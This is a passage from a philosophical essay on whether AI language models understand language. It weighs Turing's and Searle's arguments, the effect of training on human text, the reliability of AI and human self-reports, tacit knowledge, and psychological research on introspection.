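Estrada notes that the phrase "fair play" does not appear in Turing's 1950 paper, and that a machine judged by an unfair standard may still be unable to think. On Estrada's reading, Turing wanted people to judge a machine's conversation by the standards they already apply to each other's. This would also explain why conversation matters in his test. People who can hold a conversation normally count as intelligent, so a machine that can hold one should count too.

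Turing (1950) returned to the mathematical objection with a more exact version. For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, there is some question about another machine that M gets wrong or never answers. Roughly, one can design a machine D that contains a copy of M, uses it to predict whether D will ever answer "yes", and then does the opposite of what M predicts. M therefore cannot get this question right, but a person who follows the reasoning can see what D will do once M has answered. The critic concludes that people have a power that no machine has.

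Turing's main answer to the mathematical objection was that the critic has proved a limit for each machine but has only asserted that people have no such limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later showed what a comparable trap for a person might look like. He offered John Lucas, who had revived the objection, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. Turing also argued that anyone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine. Another machine may answer the same question correctly, and nobody can beat all machines at once.

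Turing also said that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. This "you too" argument is the weakest part of his reply, because an ordinary mistake in algebra is not the kind of provable limit the critic was talking about. It does counter the feeling of superiority over machines, which is all Turing used it for. His other points do not depend on people being fallible.

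The argument from consciousness came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing said that instead of arguing about it, people normally follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to abandon it rather than become solipsists.

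Turing then pointed out that people already use oral examinations to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The poet says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the poet answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The poet explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance", like a gramophone record of someone reading a sonnet.

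Catholic Insight's essay gives the critic's usual answer, that an imitation can be very good without being the thing it imitates. Its example is the signature of the baseball player Pete Rose. Even a molecule-for-molecule copy would not be his signature, because he did not write it. This is true of signatures because they depend on who made them, but a machine that imitated addition perfectly would get every sum right, and it would be odd to say that it had not really added anything. So the critic still has to show that understanding is more like signing than like adding.

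### The other minds reply and Searle's answer

Searle's critics used the same comparison against the Chinese room. They argued that he knew other people understood Chinese, or anything else, only from their behaviour, so if a computer could pass the same tests, he would have to credit it with understanding too.

Searle thought that the objection that we know other people understand only from their behavior deserved only a short answer. He said the question was what he was attributing to other people when he attributed mental states to them, not how he knew they had them. He thought the Chinese room showed that the program and its output can exist without understanding, so understanding must be something else. He added that cognitive scientists take it for granted that minds exist and can be known about, just as physicists do with physical objects.

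Searle is right that evidence for something is different from the thing itself. Smoke is evidence of fire, but a smoke machine can make smoke without fire. People can also say the right words without understanding them, as when an actor delivers a speech in a language she does not speak. Such cases are rare, so we still take fluent speech as evidence that someone knows the language. Searle has given a reason why good answers from a computer do not guarantee understanding. To show that they are weaker evidence than a person's answers, he needs to identify a relevant difference between the computer and the person.

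Searle said that if a robot behaved just like a person, he would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to it, as long as he knew nothing more about it. He would stop once he learned that a formal program fully explained its behaviour. He thought people attribute minds to apes and dogs partly because nothing else makes sense of what the animals do, and partly because the animals are made of stuff similar to ours. His point about the program depends on the Chinese room argument, which has the problems that the systems reply exposes, but his point about similar stuff doesn't depend on that argument.

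### Shared biology and one's own case

A person judging whether others understand has more to go on than their behaviour, so she need not choose, as Turing made it seem, between trusting behaviour wherever she finds it and doubting everyone but herself. She knows from her own case that sensible talk about contracts usually goes with some understanding of contracts. Other people have brains, bodies and childhoods much like hers, so she can reasonably infer that their answers come about in much the same way. A machine could produce the same answers by a quite different process.

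Because people share the same biology, one's own case supports the belief that other people understand, despite the standard objection that it is a sample of one. If a woman's car starts when she turns the key, she can expect another car of the same model to start too, even if she doesn't know which part makes it start. Her experience with the car is a weaker guide to whether a motorboat will start, but it doesn't suggest that the boat won't. Likewise, a machine's lack of human biology removes that support for believing it understands, but isn't evidence that it doesn't.

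In *The Inconsistency Critique*, a paper about what AI systems say about their inner states, Petruzella (2025) grants that biological similarity is a good reason to believe other people when they describe their experiences. But people are much less confident that insects are conscious than that mammals are, and he infers that biology stands in for other features, such as a complex nervous system or a wide range of behaviour. A critic should then say which features matter and whether a machine could have them. If the critic answers that only living things can be conscious, that claim needs its own argument.

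I think Petruzella is right that a critic has to say more than "biology". But people rely on stand-ins when they don't yet know which feature matters. The driver can reasonably trust the second car more than the boat before she learns about ignition systems.

Shared biology matters little if understanding is a set of abilities, since researchers can test a machine's abilities directly. It matters more if understanding requires experience.

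### Training on human text

The other proposed difference affects the behaviour itself. Language models train on an enormous amount of text by people who mostly understood what they were writing about. A model that has learned to continue such text will tend to sound as though it understands, and may do so even if it doesn't. Agüera y Arcas gives an example from LaMDA's training. Human raters scored possible answers to questions such as "What is your favorite island in the world?" and rated one that named Hawaii above "I don't know". LaMDA later told him that it really liked Crete and preferred it to an invented "Lambda Island" because Crete was bigger and more interesting. A person who says this has probably been to Crete, or at least read about it, and formed a liking, whereas LaMDA had been trained to name an island.

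A small calculation can make the point more precise. The odds that someone understands, after an examiner has heard good answers, are

odds before × (chance of good answers with understanding ÷ chance of good answers without it).

Suppose an examiner is undecided about whether a candidate understands a subject, with odds of 1 to 1, and the candidate then answers questions about it well. If students who understand the subject answer this well 90% of the time, and those who don't understand it do so 1% of the time, the odds that a student understands rise to 90 to 1. Suppose a language model that understood the subject would also answer this well 90% of the time, but one that didn't would still do so 45% of the time, because it has trained on thousands of explanations of the subject. The same answers then raise the odds only to 2 to 1. I made these numbers up, and nobody knows the real ones.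 But the examiner used the same rule and the same starting odds for both candidates, so the student had no unfair advantage. Parity requires a single standard, which can give different verdicts when the same answers are stronger evidence for one candidate than for the other. Shared biology matters earlier, because it raises the examiner's starting odds for a person.

This also shows why the oral examination works better for people than for machines. A few unexpected questions usually expose a student who has only memorised answers, because no student can memorise replies to every possible follow-up, but a model has far more text to draw on. Turing's questions about the summer's day are now a particularly bad test, because his paper has been reprinted so often that the answers are almost certainly in the training text of any large model.

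Defenders of AI can reply that people also learn from other people's words, as Turing meant to show when he compared a mathematician's education with instruction tables. But according to Popescu-Belis, young children hear at most a few thousand words a day, while the largest models train on as much text as the greatest public libraries hold. A child who talks sensibly about something has therefore had less opportunity than a model to pick up the right phrases without understanding the subject.

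Training on human text is a good reason to distrust a model's fluent explanations of familiar subjects, such as the causes of the First World War, which thousands of authors have explained. It would be a much weaker reason to doubt a model that solved a problem nobody had solved before, because the model could not have copied the solution from its training text. A critic could still ask how much of the work people or other software did, but it would be much harder to argue that the model only echoes human explanations.

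### The same dispute about explaining decisions

A very similar argument has gone on for some years about AI systems that help to decide who gets a loan or parole. Many people object that nobody can say how such a system reached its decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that human deciders are opaque too. Loan officers and judges can give reasons, but hunches and first impressions also influence them, and people are often wrong about their own motives. Hill, who rejects the argument, sets it out in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* roughly as follows:

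1. Opaque AI deciders are at least as transparent as human deciders.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore that concern is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues still think that people should have a right to an explanation, but they disagree with those who want it to describe a system's inner workings. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a good explanation is that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. It doesn't need to describe the state of her neurons. They argue that the same kind of explanation, based on what a system in effect believes and aims at, should be enough for machines. Otherwise, regulators might keep useful systems out of courts and hospitals for failing a standard that no judge or doctor meets.

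Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people apply a double standard by demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the research team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, the double standard rests partly on a mistake, though there could still be good reasons for it.

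In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that algorithms should face a higher standard than humans by default, although other considerations can override it. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the system that stabilised the plane, and the system pushed the nose down. It is true that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, but this leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that facts about the brain sometimes explain human behaviour better than reasons do, as when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. However, engineers can often examine and change an algorithm's design, while nobody can do the same with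 a judge's brain. The people who design algorithms are also responsible for how they turn out.

Giving a reason can also change how a person acts later. If a manager says she hires for experience, her colleagues can hold her to it, and she may take more care to hire that way in future. Her explanation can become more accurate because she gave it. An explanation that software attaches to an algorithm's decision doesn't normally change how the algorithm decides the next case.

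I find these reasons convincing for planes and parole, but they do not apply to whether a machine understands. They concern what people should demand before they rely on a system, and people can sensibly demand more of a machine because its makers can supply more. Estrada similarly allows that driverless cars may have to meet stricter safety standards than human drivers. But a system does not need more in order to understand a sentence just because engineers can inspect it more easily than a brain. Easier inspection gives them, at most, better evidence about whether the system understands.

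### Whether to believe what AI systems say about themselves

Petruzella thinks that people are also inconsistent about AI testimony. He uses the distinction between an informant and a mere source of information, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. A thermometer is a mere source. People can check its accuracy, but they don't argue with it or ask whether it is sincere. They do argue with chatbots, ask them for reasons and accept their corrections, so in practice they treat chatbots as informants. But the same people say a chatbot is "just saying that" when it says it finds a problem interesting, though not when it gives the date of the Battle of Hastings. Petruzella, who discloses that he worked on the paper with Claude Opus 4.5, suspects that people withdraw their trust exactly where it would create moral obligations.

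Petruzella says that people should treat all of a model's output as testimony or all of it as mere data, unless they have a principled reason to switch between the two. One possible reason is that the model learned to talk about feelings from human text. Petruzella answers that it learned history from human text too, so if this training discredits its statements about feelings, it should also discredit its statements about history. He does not claim that AI systems have inner states.

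This answer doesn't account for what the statements are about. A model that repeats human text about the Battle of Hastings will usually be right, whether or not it understands any history, because the text is evidence about the battle. But human text about feelings is evidence about human feelings, so a model that repeats it may be wrong about itself even if the people who wrote it were right about themselves. Similarly, people may trust a driver's account of the weather but not her account of why she was speeding.

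Petruzella considers a version of this objection and agrees that the difference is real. But he points out that nobody can check human reports of experience against an outside record either. He adds that people mostly trust factual claims, whether from one another or from a model, because they can check them. He thinks indirect checks on a model's reports may be possible, for example by comparing them with its behaviour or its internal activity. That is a good reason to investigate such reports rather than dismiss them all in advance, but it is not yet a reason to believe them.

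His complaint is stronger when it concerns denials. Many people believe a chatbot when it says that it has no feelings but blame its training when it says that it has some, although training shapes both answers. A sincere denial can also be false. Some patients with depersonalisation disorder report that they feel like automatons with no inner life, although they plainly go on having experiences. Similarly, if developers train a chatbot to say that it only predicts text and does not really understand, it will say so whether or not it understands. A critic who quotes that denial as evidence makes the same mistake as a user who believes that LaMDA likes Crete.

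## Whether understanding something requires understanding oneself

Suppose that a chatbot's statements about its own workings are all unreliable. It might still understand wiring, or the sentences it writes about wiring, unless understanding a thing requires knowing how one understands it. The reply from human self-ignorance depends on this requirement. Written out in full, it is:

1. People do not know how they understand what they say.
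2. Nobody understands what she says unless she knows how she understands it.
3. Therefore people do not understand what they say.
4. Therefore an AI system that does not understand what it says is no worse off than a person.

In conversation, people usually go straight from step 1 to step 4. Once someone adds step 2, the argument no longer supports the claim that the machine understands. Hardly anyone believes step 3, and step 4 is consistent with the critic's original claim that the machine does not understand.

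The companions-in-guilt argument works better because it runs in reverse. It starts from the fact that people understand what they say without knowing how they do it, and concludes that step 2 is false. But a critic who never accepted step 2 can agree with this argument and still deny that a chatbot understands anything.

### People who cannot say how they do it

An English speaker says "I don't have any milk" but would never say "I have any milk". If asked for the rule, she may answer that "any" goes with "not", which can't be the whole rule because she also says "Do you have any milk?" Linguists still argue about the correct rule, and nobody concludes from her incomplete answer that she doesn't understand the word.

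The philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared grammar with chess in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945). A good player follows the rules and sound tactics without thinking of them, just as people follow the rules of grammar. Ryle also imagined a bad player whose opponent shares every rule and maxim he knows. The bad player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) adds the example of a witty person who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but cannot give a recipe for doing either.

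The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. His best-known example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is a cyclist who rides perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi found the same thing in medical diagnosis and in reading faces, where it is harder to object that the person has a skill but no understanding. Students learn diagnosis at the bedside because a textbook list of symptoms is useless until they can apply it, and people recognize a mood in a face but can say only vaguely how they recognized it. He also cites experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked.

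Polanyi thought that attending to one's own workings could even interfere with understanding. If someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on her lips and tongue, the word will briefly stop meaning anything to her. This is a good reason to think that people don't understand words by watching themselves speak. It is a weaker objection to step 2, because someone could know a theory of her own speech without thinking about it while she talks.

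A defender of step 2 might say that the English speaker does know how she understands "any", but only tacitly. Polanyi similarly held that a cyclist knows the movements that keep him upright but can't say what they are. Ryle called a similar appeal to implicit knowledge a "shuffle", since a person could have all that knowledge and still perform like a fool. Critics of AI have another reason to avoid this reply. If reliably following a procedure counts as tacitly knowing how one does it, Claude 3.5 Haiku may tacitly know how it gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and critics could then no longer object that it can't describe the procedure.

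Knowing how understanding works is not enough to understand something either. Imagine a neuroscientist who has spent thirty years studying how the brain processes Finnish but has never learned the language. She can tell from a scan which word endings a speaker finds difficult. But if a colleague left her a note in Finnish saying that the building was on fire, she could not read it and would not know to leave.

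Ryle points out that a clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls them intelligent. He thought an intelligent performer also applies the standards she meets, by noticing and correcting her mistakes and learning from other people's examples. This would distinguish a clock from a person who understands something but can't say how. An English speaker applies a standard when she stops mid-sentence to rephrase. She needs no theory of her own mind to do this, and a machine could pass or fail the same test.

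### The regress

Another problem with step 2 is that, if it applies to everything one might understand, nobody with a finite mind could understand anything. To understand a sentence, a speaker would have to understand how she understands it. She would then have to understand how she understands that, and so on without end. Each stage would require new knowledge, because a theory of how the brain handles sentences does not explain how the brain handles theories.

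Ryle used an argument of this form against what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that people act intelligently only if they first consider the rules for what they are doing. He pointed out that people can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. Someone about to swim out to a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim and not a cooking recipe. If that took prior thought about which maxims to think of, he would never start swimming. Hertzberg (2023) gives a more everyday version in *Acting Automatically*. Following an instruction manual takes skill, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver. If every skill required instructions, the reader would need a second manual for using the first, so people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

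Ryle borrowed another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise and still doesn't see it. The teacher can keep adding such statements forever. The pupil lacks the ability to get from the premises to the conclusion, and more information won't give him that ability.

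Ryle's conclusion was limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that when he said knowing how comes before knowing that, he meant that people can act intelligently without first considering instructions. Someone could still require one extra step, so that understanding wiring requires knowing how one understands it, but that knowledge requires nothing further. Anyone who stops the regress there accepts that people can understand the workings of their own minds without knowing how they understand them, and so needs a reason to hold wiring to a stricter standard.

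In Wei's logic, everyday understanding of why a house burned down requires a second explanation, of why a loose joint explains the fire. This second explanation doesn't require self-understanding, because it is about joints and insulation, not the person who understands them. A person can also meet one of Wei's standards without meeting the next. The logic does have a rule about people's grasp of their own reasons, by which someone who has a reason for believing that the Earth orbits the Sun can also recognise it as her reason. But the rule applies only once, so it doesn't take her to any higher level.

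### Whether people can tell that they understand

Some philosophers connect self-awareness much more closely with understanding than with knowledge. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2001 that people may know something without knowing that they know it, but that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) explains why this view is attractive. To understand something is to grasp or "see" how things are connected, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could see a connection that is hidden from them.

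Duncan Pritchard holds a more moderate version, that people who understand something must be able to give grounds for it. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, explains why this is plausible with the example of a chicken sexer, a worker who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex. The worker may reliably tell males from females, and so know that a chick is male, but only shrug when asked why he thinks so. A person who understands why a cup spilled, however, can say that somebody's knee knocked the table.

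Grimm argues that even so, people cannot tell just by reflecting whether they understand. The electrician may feel sure that a loose joint started the kitchen fire. If a cigarette started it, she does not understand why the house burned down, although everything seems the same to her as it would if she were right.

Grimm also denies that people who understand something must be able to put it into words. Susan Carey and her colleagues showed infants between seven and ten months old a bean bag flying out from behind a screen. When the screen came away, the infants looked longer if there was nobody behind it. Grimm takes this to show that they grasped that the bag's flight depends on someone throwing it, although they could not say so. A defender of Pritchard could answer that the infants only expected a person and did not understand why the bag flew. Grimm thinks such answers tend to ask too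 much. A cook who has been chopping carrots and onions understands why her eyes are watering if she can pick out the onions as the cause, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry. The cook example is convincing, but she can at least say "onions", so it doesn't settle the dispute about the infants. Grimm allows that a special, reflective kind of understanding may require people to state their reasons, but this requirement would not apply to understanding in general.

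Even if Zagzebski is right, she does not provide the missing premise. She says that people who understand something understand *that* they do, whereas step 2 is the claim that they know *how* they do it. A mathematician may be fully aware that she is following a proof and have no idea what her brain is doing. A critic who accepts Zagzebski's view can therefore admit that people do not know their own workings, and still object that a chatbot is not aware of understanding anything. This objection is close to Penrose's, and human ignorance of the brain does not answer it.

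### Explaining the subject and explaining oneself

Teachers often tell students that they don't understand something if they cannot explain it. They mean an explanation of the subject, so this rule doesn't show that understanding something requires understanding oneself. An apprentice who is asked in an exam why a fuse blew should be able to say that the heater and the kettle together drew too much current. She still passes if she has no idea how she came up with the answer. Likewise, a chatbot that correctly explains why the fuse blew should not fail because it cannot say how it found the explanation.

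Failing to explain the fuse is different, because most electricians can explain it. If a critic shows that a particular chatbot can't, pointing out that electricians don't know how their brains work doesn't answer the criticism.

The teacher's rule has exceptions. A person who cannot explain something may still understand it. Ryle notes that a man may know how to behave without knowing how to give good advice, since giving advice also takes an ability to abstract, to express oneself and to impress other people. Some people can state a fact without being able to use it. In another of Ryle's examples, a man can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but when he hears how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thought people would say that the man no longer really knows the distance he recites.

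The philosopher Alison Hills puts more weight on being able to use reasons. On her account, someone who understands why a lie was wrong can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. A person who has only heard from a trusted friend that the lie was wrong lacks this kind of control over the reasons.

Control over reasons depends on whether the reasons people give really guide what they do, and it does not require knowing how they do so. Self-understanding still seems more important here, since it is natural to think that people control their reasons only if they know what those reasons are. Suppose a teacher gives an essay a low mark and says that its argument is weak. If the weak argument determined the mark, she was in control, even if she can't describe how she weighed it. If she would have given the same mark to any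 essay in such untidy handwriting, the weak argument did not determine the mark, though her criticism of the essay may still be true.

A critic can also ask whether the reasons a model states affect its answers. The defender cannot dismiss this question by saying that people's stated reasons are often not their real ones. When we find out that a teacher's marks depended on handwriting rather than the reasons she gave, we think she failed to meet a reasonable standard, not that the standard should be dropped.

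### Which critics the reply answers

The fact that humans do not fully understand themselves answers the objection that a model cannot understand its answers because it cannot say how it reached them. An English speaker can understand "any" without being able to say how she uses it. Models sometimes give false accounts of their workings, but this doesn't support the objection either, since cyclists also give false accounts of how they ride. This reply holds however accurately models turn out to report on themselves.

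Pointing out that people do not fully understand themselves does not answer Searle's Chinese room argument. The man in the room can say exactly how he produced each answer, because he looked up every rule himself, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle's objection therefore cannot be that the room lacks self-knowledge.

The fact that humans don't fully understand themselves doesn't answer several arguments that AI systems lack understanding. Harnad, Bender and Koller say that a text-only system has no connection to the things its words stand for. A woman who can't explain how she recognises a coconut has still seen coconuts, whereas the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has only intercepted messages about them. Penrose says that machines lack awareness, which people can have without knowing how their brains produce it. Other critics say that models rely on shortcuts. A child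 may be unable to describe how he adds and still use a method that works for any two numbers, but BERT's reliance on words such as "not" would have been a shortcut even if the model could have described it.

However, human self-ignorance weakens some of the evidence for these objections. Critics sometimes argue that a model calculates which token is likely to come next, whereas they grasp what a sentence means and choose words to express a thought. This compares engineers' account of the model's mechanism with the critics' impression of their own. If the cyclist can be wrong about how he balances, a reader can be wrong about how she reads, and she cannot rule out by introspection that her brain also does a great deal of prediction. A person may also notice a feeling of understanding whenever she understands something, but she cannot tell from this whether the feeling helps her understand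 or merely comes with it.

None of this makes it likely that people understand things in the way language models produce text. A cyclist who learns that he was wrong about how he balances has not learned that he balances like a gyroscope. People can also be wrong about how they understand and still be right that they do. Searle may not have known what went on in his brain when he read English, but he had good reason to believe that he understood English and not Chinese. Besides introspection, he had the evidence that he could explain an English story to a friend but couldn't tell anyone which Chinese symbol meant "hamburger".

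## How well people know their own minds and their own subjects

Psychologists have tested the claim that humans do not fully understand themselves, though people who make it usually treat it as common knowledge. Researchers mostly ask people why they did something, then check their answers against an experiment that reveals the cause. The early experiments found some serious mistakes. Later ones found that people know a good deal about how they choose, at least in simple cases.

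### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a famous example of these mistakes. The researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked.

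In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later the students had to name a detergent, and those who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Eight such cues raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

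Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking inward. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague gave women the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in five details, such as whether the applicant had superb grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, meaning that their reports tended to run opposite to the real effects. Other women, who never saw a file and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate as the readers on every rating. So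 even when the readers were right, they may just have been relying on the common belief that good grades are a sign of intelligence.

These correlations are rough, since they compare group averages for only five details, and they can't show what any one reader knew. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. (They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

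Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced their choice. People tend to inspect a row of items one at a time from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, she ends up with the last one, because the pairs are identical. She chooses by comparing quality, and position matters only because it sets the order. Similarly, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask the shoppers whether they compared the pairs one after another.

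This defends only part of what the shopper might say. She is right if she says that she chose the pair because it seemed the best, but wrong if she says that it seemed the best because of its finer knit, since all four pairs had the same knit. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. It does seem unfair to expect a shopper to know by introspection that position influenced her, because she would have to know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order, and she saw them in only one. Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of shoppers to discover the effect, and they found it by accident while trying to study the influence of smell.

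### Reasons for a choice that someone else made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

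Participants noticed at once that the faces had been swapped in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even counting every later sign of suspicion, they detected at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports a similar result with jam and tea in a supermarket-style tasting, where people explained their choice while tasting what was presented as that choice again. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

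People's reasons for choosing faces they had not chosen were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for their real choices. Some must have been invented, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but invented account of why one did something. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, and that participants had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on.

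Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of the result, on which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation has to be proved. The experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be false, so confidence and detail are poor signs of truth. It doesn't show how often people invent reasons when nobody is tricking them. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising a smile when the woman on the card in their hand looked solemn. They had missed the swap but correctly remembered what they liked. Many other answers were too general to fit one face better than the other.

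Neuroscientists have heard stranger explanations from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. It also controls the right hand and receives visual information from the right of where the person is looking, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. They asked why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

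The speaking hemisphere had not seen any snow, so it could not have known why the left hand chose the shovel. Yet it gave a sensible explanation with no sign of guessing. Gazzaniga thought the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that does this all the time, in everyone. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few brain surgery patients. An ordinary person's speaking hemisphere has access to much more of what guides her hands, and even this patient correctly explained the choice of the chicken.

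### When people report correctly

In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended asking people to say whatever passes through their minds while they work on a problem, instead of questioning them afterwards about their reasons. Someone multiplying 24 by 6 might mutter "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two", which reveals her method. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to at the time, and that many of the classic failures of self-report came from asking about things people had never attended to or had already forgotten. Later experiments comparing the methods found substantial forgetting or fabrication when people described their thoughts after finishing a task.

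Newell and Shanks set similar requirements for any test of self-knowledge. The question should be about what actually guided the decision, come as soon as possible, and give people the same cues they had when they decided. They think studies often seem to reveal ignorance because the studies don't meet these requirements. In one study, 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their decisions. But people may know more about their own habits than they can put into numbers. In another study, doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they saw twelve bar charts of how different doctors had weighed the patients' symptoms and histories, and each picked the three that looked most like their own decisions. Random picks would have included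 the doctor's own chart 25% of the time, and the doctors' picks included it 48% of the time.

From findings like these, Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little good evidence that unconscious influences shape people's decisions. Shanks and Newell note in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* that many commentators agreed, though others worried that readers would take the lack of good evidence as proof that there are no such influences. The review also covers only decisions in the sense of choices between actions, and it excludes the processing by which the visual system identifies what is in front of someone. So it doesn't explain much about how people recognise a face or follow a sentence.

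The most careful recent test is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the simplest model of such choices, a person scores each home as

(weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen quality) + …

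and takes the home with the higher score. If someone keeps choosing larger homes with worse kitchens, she must give size more weight. The researchers worked out each person's weights from the choices and compared them with the weights the person reported. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at size, because earlier studies had wrongly assumed that everyone weighs up everything.

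The weights people reported had an average correlation with their measured weights of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in a second, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding people who did so still left averages of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People found it harder to say how they had combined the attributes, and between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

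Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers had much more information than the women who guessed about the job applicant, but they still did worse than the people who had made the choices. For homes, the choosers' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the measured weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that if outsiders can explain someone's choices as well as she can, we need not suppose that she has any special access to her mind, but in these studies the outsiders could not. The result also surprised specialists. When the researchers described the homes task to them, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

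However, the task made self-knowledge fairly easy. The homes appeared as tables of attributes, and the researchers told people from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Someone viewing a real flat has no such table, and may never notice that the smell of fresh bread has raised their opinion of the kitchen. Morris and colleagues also can't rule out that people relied on other knowledge about themselves, such as that they hate small homes. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

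### What people can and cannot report

The two sides agree about more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows better than any observer what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans to do. They deny that she can observe the processes that produce these thoughts and feelings. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it will probably just come to mind. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to have observed how he remembered it, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

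An old experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows that people can accurately report the steps in their thinking while being wrong about what prompted them. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, usually within 45 seconds. One of them, a psychology professor, said he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys in trees, and he probably had. But fewer than a third of the participants mentioned Maier's hint, even under persistent questioning. When Maier gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, they all said the useless one had helped them.

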